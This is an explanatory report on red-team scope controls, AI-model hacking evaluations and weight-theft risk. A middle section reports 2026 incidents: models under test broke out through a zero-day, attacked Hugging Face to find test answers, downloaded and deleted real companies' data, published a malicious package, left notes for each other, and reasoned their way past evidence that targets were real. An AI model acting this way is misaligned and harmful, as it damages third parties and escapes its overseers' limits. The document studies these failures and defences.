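The second Polish heating plant shows why a drill should include an attacker. Its operators reset the locked controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased logs that investigators wanted. They began at about 7:30 a.m., but the hackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. In a realistic drill, a red team would keep its access during the recovery and, on a replica, try to break the restored machines again. Staff would have to decide whether to restore the service at once or first save the evidence and shut the intruders out.

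An AI developer's protections against sabotage can conflict with its protections against theft. Keeping copies of the weights in several places limits the damage a wiper can do, but each additional copy can also be stolen, so RAND advises developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. One compromise is a single encrypted backup kept offline, with its key stored elsewhere. A drill with the real backup would bring the file and key together, so the red team should use a dummy file to test who could take a copy while others restore the service.

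## How limits are enforced during a test, and how AI testers crossed them

Most of the limits described so far are contract terms, which a tester can break by mistyping an address. Red teams therefore back up their written rules with technical controls, approvals and a quick way to stop the test. In 2026, models that several AI developers were testing for hacking ability got into the systems of real organisations. The developers found that their tests had lacked such safeguards or that the safeguards had failed.

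### From a written rule to a working one

If a bank's scope document lists 400 internet addresses, the red team can load the list into a gateway, a machine that all its attack traffic must pass through, and set it to block traffic to any other address. This keeps a mistyped address from sending an attack outside the scope. Someone other than the tester should control the list, because a tester who is close to reaching the test's goal may be tempted to add an address without asking.

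A gateway can't control a program that runs on its own after testers install it inside the bank. The European Commission requires "scope and date kill switches", though its regulation doesn't define them. Typically, the program checks the date and which network it is on, and shuts itself down if either is wrong.

Some steps need a person's approval. The control team leader and the authority's test managers must approve any change to the target systems or flags. The rules of engagement can also require testers to call the control team before a risky step, such as running an exploit that might crash a server.

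GitLab can halt a covert test without revealing it to everyone. Its security directors can ask in a private chat channel whether something suspicious is the red team's work, and the team pauses all covert activity until it can give a definite answer. If someone else is responsible, the person who asked can keep the red team paused while colleagues deal with the real intruder. To make the question easier to answer, the testers log each technique with its time and source address.

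The European Commission requires testers, after the attack phase, to shut down the servers that control their programs, remove their backdoors, securely delete the passwords they collected and tell the bank which accounts they got into. They must also have a procedure for backups. A backup the bank made during the test may contain the testers' malware, and restoring it after the cleanup would put the malware back.

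### When an address changes hands

These controls depend on an accurate list, but the list can go out of date during a 12-week test. Suppose the bank's engineers, who don't know about the test, give up a rented cloud server in week five, and the cloud host reassigns the server's address to a dental clinic. The gateway still allows traffic to that address, so the testers could attack the clinic while following their instructions.

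Ownership can also be unclear from the start, for example when several companies' websites share one address. The control team can send the testers a fresh list from the bank's cloud account daily, which would catch the clinic's address within a day. Testers can also look for a sign that a machine belongs to the bank before going further, but they have to connect to it to do so.

### Tests of AI models' hacking ability

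AI developers test how well their models can hack so that they can choose suitable safeguards before release. Unlike contracted tests of a client's defences, these tests measure the model's own abilities. The model usually attacks a fictional company on purpose-built machines and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag. Developers often switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from using the model this way, so keeping its attacks inside the test environment depends heavily on the barrier around it.

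In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models had entered outside systems during such tests.

| Developer and model | What the model was told | Internet connection | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | To solve advanced hacking problems | None directly; the models broke out through an internal service | Hugging Face, and four accounts on other services |
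| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | That it was in a simulation without internet access | Left open by mistake | Unnamed third parties |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | Left open by mistake | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Left open by mistake | 15 systems that ran its malicious package, and a security company's database |
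| Anthropic: internal research model | The same | Left open by mistake | One company's application |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Not reported | Left open by mistake | One unnamed company |
| Google: Gemini | Not reported, but Google says the model took the sites to be in scope | Left open by mistake | Three companies |

### The boundary that nobody had closed

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking ability. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). But Anthropic's earliest incident was in January and Google's were in May, and Irregular didn't notify the developers until late July. The tests seem to have lacked proper isolation,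 at least some of the time, for months before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed its own case. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, after a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

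Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company it had reached was real, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable from the test network. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public site for Python software, where the package stayed for about an hour. The model then used a login from one of the systems that installed the package to enter a security company's database.

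The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, a position in which a human tester could have phoned the control team.

In July Anthropic concluded that these were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended. By September it had changed its mind, saying that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as coming from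 real systems about 1% of the time.

Meta disclosed less. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a news report quoted in Willison (2026). Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta said the incident was neither an escape from a sealed environment nor a sophisticated attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective.

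Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A Google vice-president says in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's system, and that the events show the importance of training models to act responsibly. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

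### How OpenAI's models broke out

OpenAI also had incidents with Irregular's open connection, but its test environment had no direct internet access in the case involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). The models could install software only through an internal service, and they escaped by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in it. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

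Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, summarised the company's later technical report, which found warning signs more than two months earlier:

1. On 8 May a model with an impossible task, which OpenAI had set by accident, tried to use the internal service to fetch files from the internet.
2. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for each other on the service.
3. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and disallowed internet access that month.
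4. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged that agents were compromising the service, but the run continued.
5. On 4 July the service failed, and OpenAI took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

Some commentators blame the summer's incidents more on sloppy testing than on the models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the Irregular cases as a problem of supplier management. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that security standards already several years old could have prevented the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is clearly right about the open connection, since the models could not have reached anyone without it. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had a barrier and its models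 found a new way through. Still, someone might have prevented the attack by stopping the run on 27 June.

### A limit in the prompt

Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and never said which systems were in scope. This leaves open whether a clear rule would have kept the models within limits.

Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one more turn of its own activity, and 40% after three turns. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a rule given at the start would have had to remain effective for far more than three turns.

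Mythos 5 may be a particularly bad case. In a simulated version of its test, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But even 30% is far too high when only the prompt sets a test's limits.

A monitor can also fail if it relies on the tester's account. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

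Human testers are much less likely to forget a rule within three steps, and they can go to prison for breaking it. But they also make mistakes and misjudge who owns a system, so the limits in their instructions also need a technical barrier. The control team should check that barrier before the test starts. It can ask the testers to connect to a machine the client owns but has left off the list, and confirm that the gateway blocks them.

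### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for its testing partners:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the partner checks this before every evaluation.
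- The partner confirms that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.
- A monitor watches the model's actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside its scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

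Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, ideally inside a second sealed environment. In its own tests, Anthropic added a tool that blocks suspected escape attempts before they run.

Tests that need a live internet connection are harder to contain. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic now plans to work with outside evaluators to examine whether they can reliably detect and halt such runs. Contracted red teams are also harder to contain because they usually have to work over the internet.

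OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests and isolate risky projects. According to Otto, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves the problem. This addresses the failure of 27 June. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, and Irregular said it had fixed all known issues.

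These changes did not end the problem across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's real website and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

### Who is liable

It is unsettled who is liable when a model under test damages a third party's system. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, listed legal liability among the significant questions still open in August. Unauthorised-access offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and nothing public suggests anyone at these companies meant a model to enter an outside system. A victim would probably find it easier to sue for negligence, and could cite the unchecked connection at Irregular or the alarm at OpenAI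 as evidence.

The victim would also have to decide whom to sue. Meta attributed the error to Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said both could have prevented it. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that is not an admission of legal liability.

Contracted tests deal with part of this problem in advance. The European Commission requires a bank's outside testers to carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The client's authorisation letter may protect the testers from claims by the client, but the dental clinic never signed it and could still sue.

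American officials have so far concentrated on getting information. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A Senate letter to Meta (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident reporting system. This might help victims learn about an intrusion sooner, but it would not by itself determine who has to compensate them.

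## What a passed test shows when some routes were excluded

Suppose a red team keeps to its scope and rules and fails to reach the model weights. How much this should reassure the developer's board depends on how many routes the contract excluded and whether those routes pass through defences the team tested.

### Five routes and two tests

The numbers in this example are invented. A state attacker has five ways to steal a developer's weights: breaking in over the internet, deceiving an employee, bribing an employee, or going through a supplier or the cloud host. Each has a 20% chance of success. The routes are independent, so the outcome on one doesn't change the odds on another. The contract lets the red team try only the break-in and the deception. After the team fails at both, the developer lowers its estimate of the chance of success from 20% to 5% for each of those two routes.

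An attacker who tries all five routes comes away with nothing only if every one of them fails. If p₁ to p₅ are the routes' chances of success, the risk of theft is:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, before the test and 1 − (0.95² × 0.8³), or about 54%, after it.

| | Attacker tries all five routes | Attacker takes only the best route |
|---|---|---|
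| No test | 67% | 20% |
| Passed test of two routes | 54% | 20% |
| Passed test of all five routes | 23% | 5% |

The right-hand column is for an attacker who gets one attempt and knows which routes are weakest. Testing two routes does not lower that attacker's chance of success, because three routes remain at 20%. Most real attackers probably fall between the two columns, because they can try more than once but a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

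The drop from 20% to 5% also needs justifying. Part of it can come from repairs, if the team finds small weaknesses and the developer fixes them. The rest comes from treating the team's failure as evidence that the route is closed, and that evidence is only as good as the team. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a route is open to the attacker, and the testers would find an existing opening with probability d. After a pass, the chance that the route is open is:

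0.2(1 − d) ÷ [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

For a pass to lower the estimate to 5% without any repairs, the testers must be able to find about 79% of the openings that the attacker could use. If they can find only half, a pass lowers the estimate to 11%, and the overall risk falls to about 60% instead of 54%.

Finding 79% would be hard. The EU's minimum for a bank test is three outside testers and a 12-week attack, or 36 person-weeks. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state agency as comparable to 100 people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. That is about 5,200 person-weeks, more than 140 times the EU minimum. For a top-priority operation, RAND's figures are 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A small team can still find many of the same openings, since a badly configured server is easy to spot. But the comparison suggests that a pass is weaker evidence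 of security against the most capable states, even on the routes the team tried.

### When the routes share a defence

RAND gives some support to the assumption of independence, noting that attack methods from separate categories can often act as independent paths to the weights. For example, a thief can take a spare copy left on a poorly protected server, however good the security is elsewhere.

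Many routes share a defence, though. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting in on each route, and must then move the weights past the same exit control, such as a limit on outgoing data. This control has a 50% chance of having a flaw the attacker can use. Each route still has a 20% chance of success. But if the exit control has no such flaw, all five routes fail, so the risk from an attacker who tries them all is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%, compared with 67% when the routes were independent.

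Now suppose the red team starts inside the network, attacks only the exit control and fails, and the developer lowers its estimate of the chance of a usable flaw in that control from 50% to 10%. The estimated overall risk falls to about 9%, although nobody has tested any way in.

That result depends on every route passing through the exit control. If the cloud host holds both the weights and the keys to decrypt them, an intruder there bypasses the control, and the chance of success through the host stays at 20%. The overall risk is then about 27%. An attacker who picks the best route has a 20% chance of success, the same as before the test.

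Progress on one route can also make another easier. The forum members who reached Claude Mythos Preview combined a contractor's account with information leaked from a different company. An attacker who can combine partial successes like this has a better chance than either formula gives. A developer that spends its whole security budget fixing the red team's findings may also neglect the routes the team never tried.

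### What a leg-up can replace

If testers can't bribe an engineer, the control team can give them the engineer's login and let them continue from there, which is a good answer to the first calculation.

This means treating the forbidden step as certain to succeed. Suppose the testers start with the engineer's access and fail to get the weights out, and the developer concludes that the remaining steps have a 5% chance of success. Then the whole bribery route has at most a 5% chance, however likely an engineer is to take the bribe. The developer doesn't have to estimate that likelihood, which it has no way to measure.

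The same reasoning applies to many other substitutes described earlier, such as using a copied session in place of an infected home computer. In each case, the forbidden step leads into systems that the team is allowed to attack.

The 5% is an upper bound only if the leg-up gives the testers at least as much as the forbidden step would have. A state that can recruit one engineer might recruit two, which would defeat a rule that two people must approve every copy. If the control team hands over only one login, the test won't reveal this weakness. A real recruit can also answer a suspicious colleague's questions, wait months for a good moment and explain which alarms nobody reads. The control team can allow for some of this by giving the testers a second login and a cooperative insider to talk to.

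Leg-ups also remove the chance that someone would have noticed the forbidden step, which makes the result too pessimistic. That is safer than a result that is too optimistic.

RAND builds a similar idea into its higher security levels. It recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed, and reviewers should test each one separately and treat any layer's failure as a failure of the whole system. In effect, the testers get a leg-up past every other layer, which avoids a common problem with tests that start from outside, where a team stuck at the first layer learns nothing about the second.

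Leg-ups don't work when the excluded route bypasses the developer's systems altogether. An intruder at the cloud host who can read the weights and the keys has no further steps to take, so the control team could only hand testers the flag itself, which the ECB tells banks not to do. Storm-0558 was in the same position as this intruder when it forged logins at Microsoft and read customers' email without attacking the customers.

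The same applies to any other organisation that holds a usable copy, such as a supplier that stores a backup or a customer that runs the model on its own machines. Even a year of excellent work by the developer's red team might not show how well that organisation protects its copy.

The developer can sometimes redesign such a route so that there is something to test, for example by keeping the keys on a server it controls, or it can remove the route. Under RAND's measures for SL3, no outside service has access to the weights, and RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet its storage requirements for SL4.

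### Sorting RAND's 38 methods

RAND groups its 38 methods of stealing weights into nine categories. The table below sorts the methods by whose permission a test would need, assuming the developer owns its offices and server rooms. The sorting is a judgement, and a few methods could reasonably go in another column.

| RAND's category | The developer can authorise a test alone | Someone else must also consent | Forbidden, or beyond what testers can do |
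|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws, whether or not a fix exists; individual zero-days | | A large stock of zero-days |
| Using existing logins | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed logins; widening access | | |
| Undermining the access control system | Flaws in its encryption or code | Deliberate backdoors; secret keys | |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings; spare copies of the weights; weaker ways to log in | | |
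| Attacks specific to AI | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that run code; two ways of copying a model through its answers | Tampering with machine-learning suppliers | |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Crossing into isolated networks; reading secrets from signals that equipment gives off | Wiretaps | |
| Physical access | Entering the site; evading its locks; planting devices; opening protected hardware | Devices kept elsewhere | Armed break-in; military takeover |
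| Supply chain | | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information | |
| Human intelligence | Placing a job candidate | | Bribery; extortion; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation approves |

The developer can authorise tests of 23 of the 38 methods by itself. Eight need somebody else's consent, and seven are forbidden or out of reach. If the developer rents its data centre, most of the physical methods also need somebody else's consent.

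A test of the first column does not necessarily cover 60% of the risk, since a thief may need only one method that works. RAND scored each method by the chance that a single operation could carry it out against an average technology company with only basic security. The human-intelligence row is particularly worrying because all five of its methods scored above 80% for a top-priority state operation. For a standard operation by a leading agency, bribery and extortion scored between 60% and 80%, and the other three between 40% and 60%.

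Those scores are much higher than the 20% in the worked example, but RAND counted a method as successful even if it only brought the thief closer to the weights and other steps remained. The scores are also rough averages, and the experts disagreed widely about this category. A developer with strict access controls should do better than the average company.

Leg-ups can make up for much of what the right-hand column lists. Bribery and extortion usually yield an employee's access, and a stock of zero-days yields control of particular machines, so testers can be given either at the start. Leverage over the organisation is harder to imitate. It presumably includes pressure from investors, since vetting them is one of RAND's measures for SL4. A chief executive who gives in to that pressure can change the rules that the testers were checking.

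The middle column lists the vendors and secret keys through which an attacker can directly reach the weights. If their owner refuses consent to testing, giving the testers a leg-up, meaning access or information they did not obtain themselves, may not help.

The list is also incomplete. RAND assumes capable states have methods unknown to outside experts, and many of the national-security specialists it interviewed said the public never hears about most attacks by well-resourced states.

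### What RAND and the SL5 standard require of testers

RAND first recommends outside testing at SL2, where an accredited company must review and penetration-test the system. The requirements then become much stricter.

| Level | Main tests that RAND adds |
|---|---|
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, attempts to enter buildings, and a well-funded outside red team with design documents, source code and employee logins |
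| SL4 | Continuing research into attacks on the software that handles the weights, physical red-teaming of the place that stores them, and repeated attempts to get the weights out |
| SL5 | A permanent team that searches for zero-days |

At SL3 the red team can ask for any access or information that would let it test another part of the system. This rule is more generous than the EU's for banks, where testers write down most leg-ups in advance.

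Some of the SL4 tests start at the final stage of a theft. Developers place a program beside the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. Human testers also start on the machine that stores the weights and look for ways to get information out. These tests can provide evidence about many routes at once, as in the example with a shared exit control, including some routes the team could never lawfully try from the beginning.

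RAND presents its measures as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, no passed test should reassure a developer about that kind of operation.

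Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of a more detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current practice at these developers falls short of SL5, and on the present path they will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

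The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It has no red-team requirement of its own, but it does require some testing:

- Developers must regularly test whether information can leave the system, at intervals they choose.
- They must check a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The chips should keep their memory hidden from the computer they sit in, prove which software they are running and reject unsigned code.
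- They must inspect critical hardware for tampering before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays.

Thiergart and colleagues' design makes the tests more informative. It puts the model weights in sealed enclaves, on a network with no outside connection, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The limit is supposed to hold even if nobody detects the thief.

Testers can measure such a limit directly. RAND's benchmark for SL5 allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to copy. RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, and advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their full size. At a tenth of the size, a patient attacker could copy the model in four months.

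Thiergart and colleagues want large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which a network speed limit does not protect from theft. A red team should therefore also try to intercept a dummy disk between two sites and obtain the key.

People are a bigger gap. The draft describes private background checks as inherently limited and suggests developers may need the government's help. It also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, but lists the value of this self-certification as an open question.

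### What developers disclose about their own tests

To interpret a pass, an outsider needs to know which systems and actions the contract excluded, what help the testers received and how long they worked.

The industry's general statements don't go into this detail. In June, Meserole (2026) testified to a House subcommittee for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In his testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, he named penetration testing and red-teaming among the foundational controls for securing advanced AI, but didn't describe the scope, exclusions or results of any member's tests. The hearing was about AI and cybersecurity in general, so the omission doesn't show that the companies do little testing or publish nothing about it elsewhere.

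Anthropic and OpenAI have given far more detail about failures. Their accounts of models that broke into outside systems during tests are only indirect evidence of how easily an intruder could steal the weights. OpenAI's report on the axios attack is more relevant, but it covers only one route, which a real attacker happened to use.

Commitments to a security level are another form of disclosure, and they can be weak. In 2025, Nevo reviewed two companies' commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since. Nevo led the RAND study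 that defined the security levels he used.

Developers have a fair reason to keep some results secret, because a report on which defences failed would help an attacker. Publishing the exclusions would probably do little harm, since a foreign intelligence service can guess that an AI developer's testers don't bribe people or break into Amazon. For customers and regulators, the list of exclusions would be the most useful part of the report. GitLab already publishes its red team's rules, including what the team may not do.

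### The auditors due under the White House accord

Outside auditors might be able to see what developers don't publish. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

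The accord set no deadlines at first. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on 3 December to set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force (Ruberry (2026) reported their appointment in *Trump unveils AI task force*).

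Press reports describe the auditors' job in general terms. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, with no penalty for missing the December 31 deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

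"Model safety" usually refers to how a model behaves and what people can do with it. A model that behaves safely can still be stored on a poorly protected server, and a thief who copies it can remove the safeguards that the auditor checked. The January standards might extend the auditors' work to protecting the weights. Unless they do, nobody should assume that an auditor's approval covers theft.

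An auditor who does look at theft should ask for the red team's test plan as well as its final report, because a summary like the EU's attestation may not list the techniques the team was forbidden to use. The auditor should also ask who else holds a copy of the weights or the keys, since leg-ups can't cover those routes.

### Red teams from intelligence agencies

Nevo argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced state techniques. He proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The teams would use zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' logins, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly.

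In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure while private companies try to poison the models. Their main worry is tampering, in which an attacker secretly trains a model to serve the attacker's interests. Poisoning tests would also need exclusions. One way to poison a model is to plant text on public websites that developers use for training, but a red team that did this could contaminate other companies' models. It would have to add the text to a private copy of the training data instead.

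Unless Congress passed a new law, a government red team would probably need the developer's consent and would face much the same limits at the developer's suppliers. The exemption for intelligence agencies in American hacking law doesn't itself authorise an exercise, and CISA can test only federal agencies without permission.

A new law could lift some exclusions and not others.

| Usual exclusion | What a new US law could do | What would remain |
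|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and cloud hosts | Require American ones to accept tests | Risk to their other customers, and foreign law for suppliers abroad |
| Telephone networks | Require carriers to take part | The privacy of the people on the calls |
| Employees' devices and homes | Very little, because of constitutional limits on searches | Nearly the whole exclusion |
| Bribery | Permit staged offers | Harm to an employee who accepts |
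| Threats and blackmail | Nothing that a government should permit | The whole exclusion |
| Outages and destruction | Very little, since owners can already consent to damage on their own systems | The damage itself |

The constitutional limits are serious. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search a home, and a judge needs evidence of a crime to issue an ordinary one, so a wish to make a test realistic isn't enough. The law governing the CIA also denies it police powers and internal security functions. Staged bribes are easier to justify legally, since the FBI already uses them in criminal investigations, but the other objections would remain.

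The case for a new law is therefore strongest for hosts and suppliers. Leg-ups can't replace testing the routes through their systems, and a developer can now test those routes only if the owner agrees. A government team with the power to attack an American cloud host, and a duty to protect the host's other customers, could run tests that a contract between a developer and a security company can't authorize.

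Using zero-days would create a conflict of interest for the NSA. If the agency uses an unknown flaw in a common firewall and then tells the developer about it, the manufacturer will soon fix the flaw and the agency will lose a tool. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, the developer can't make the repair that Nevo wants to require. Giving the testers a leg-up past the firewall would avoid the conflict.

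An intelligence agency's knowledge might be more useful than its tools. The agency knows how its officers recruit people and combine attack routes, so it could tell a control team which leg-ups are realistic. Developers can get some of this experience without putting the government in charge, because former intelligence officers already work for commercial security companies.

Developers might also hesitate to show an intelligence agency exactly how to break in, especially if they have customers abroad. RAND notes that weights are much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Congress could limit how the agencies use what they learn, but foreign customers would have to trust the agencies to obey those limits.

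The results would probably be classified as well. A developer could then announce that it had passed an NSA test, which would sound more impressive than any commercial result. Outsiders could not find out what the NSA had agreed not to try. The government could reduce that problem by publishing an unclassified list of the exclusions for each exercise.
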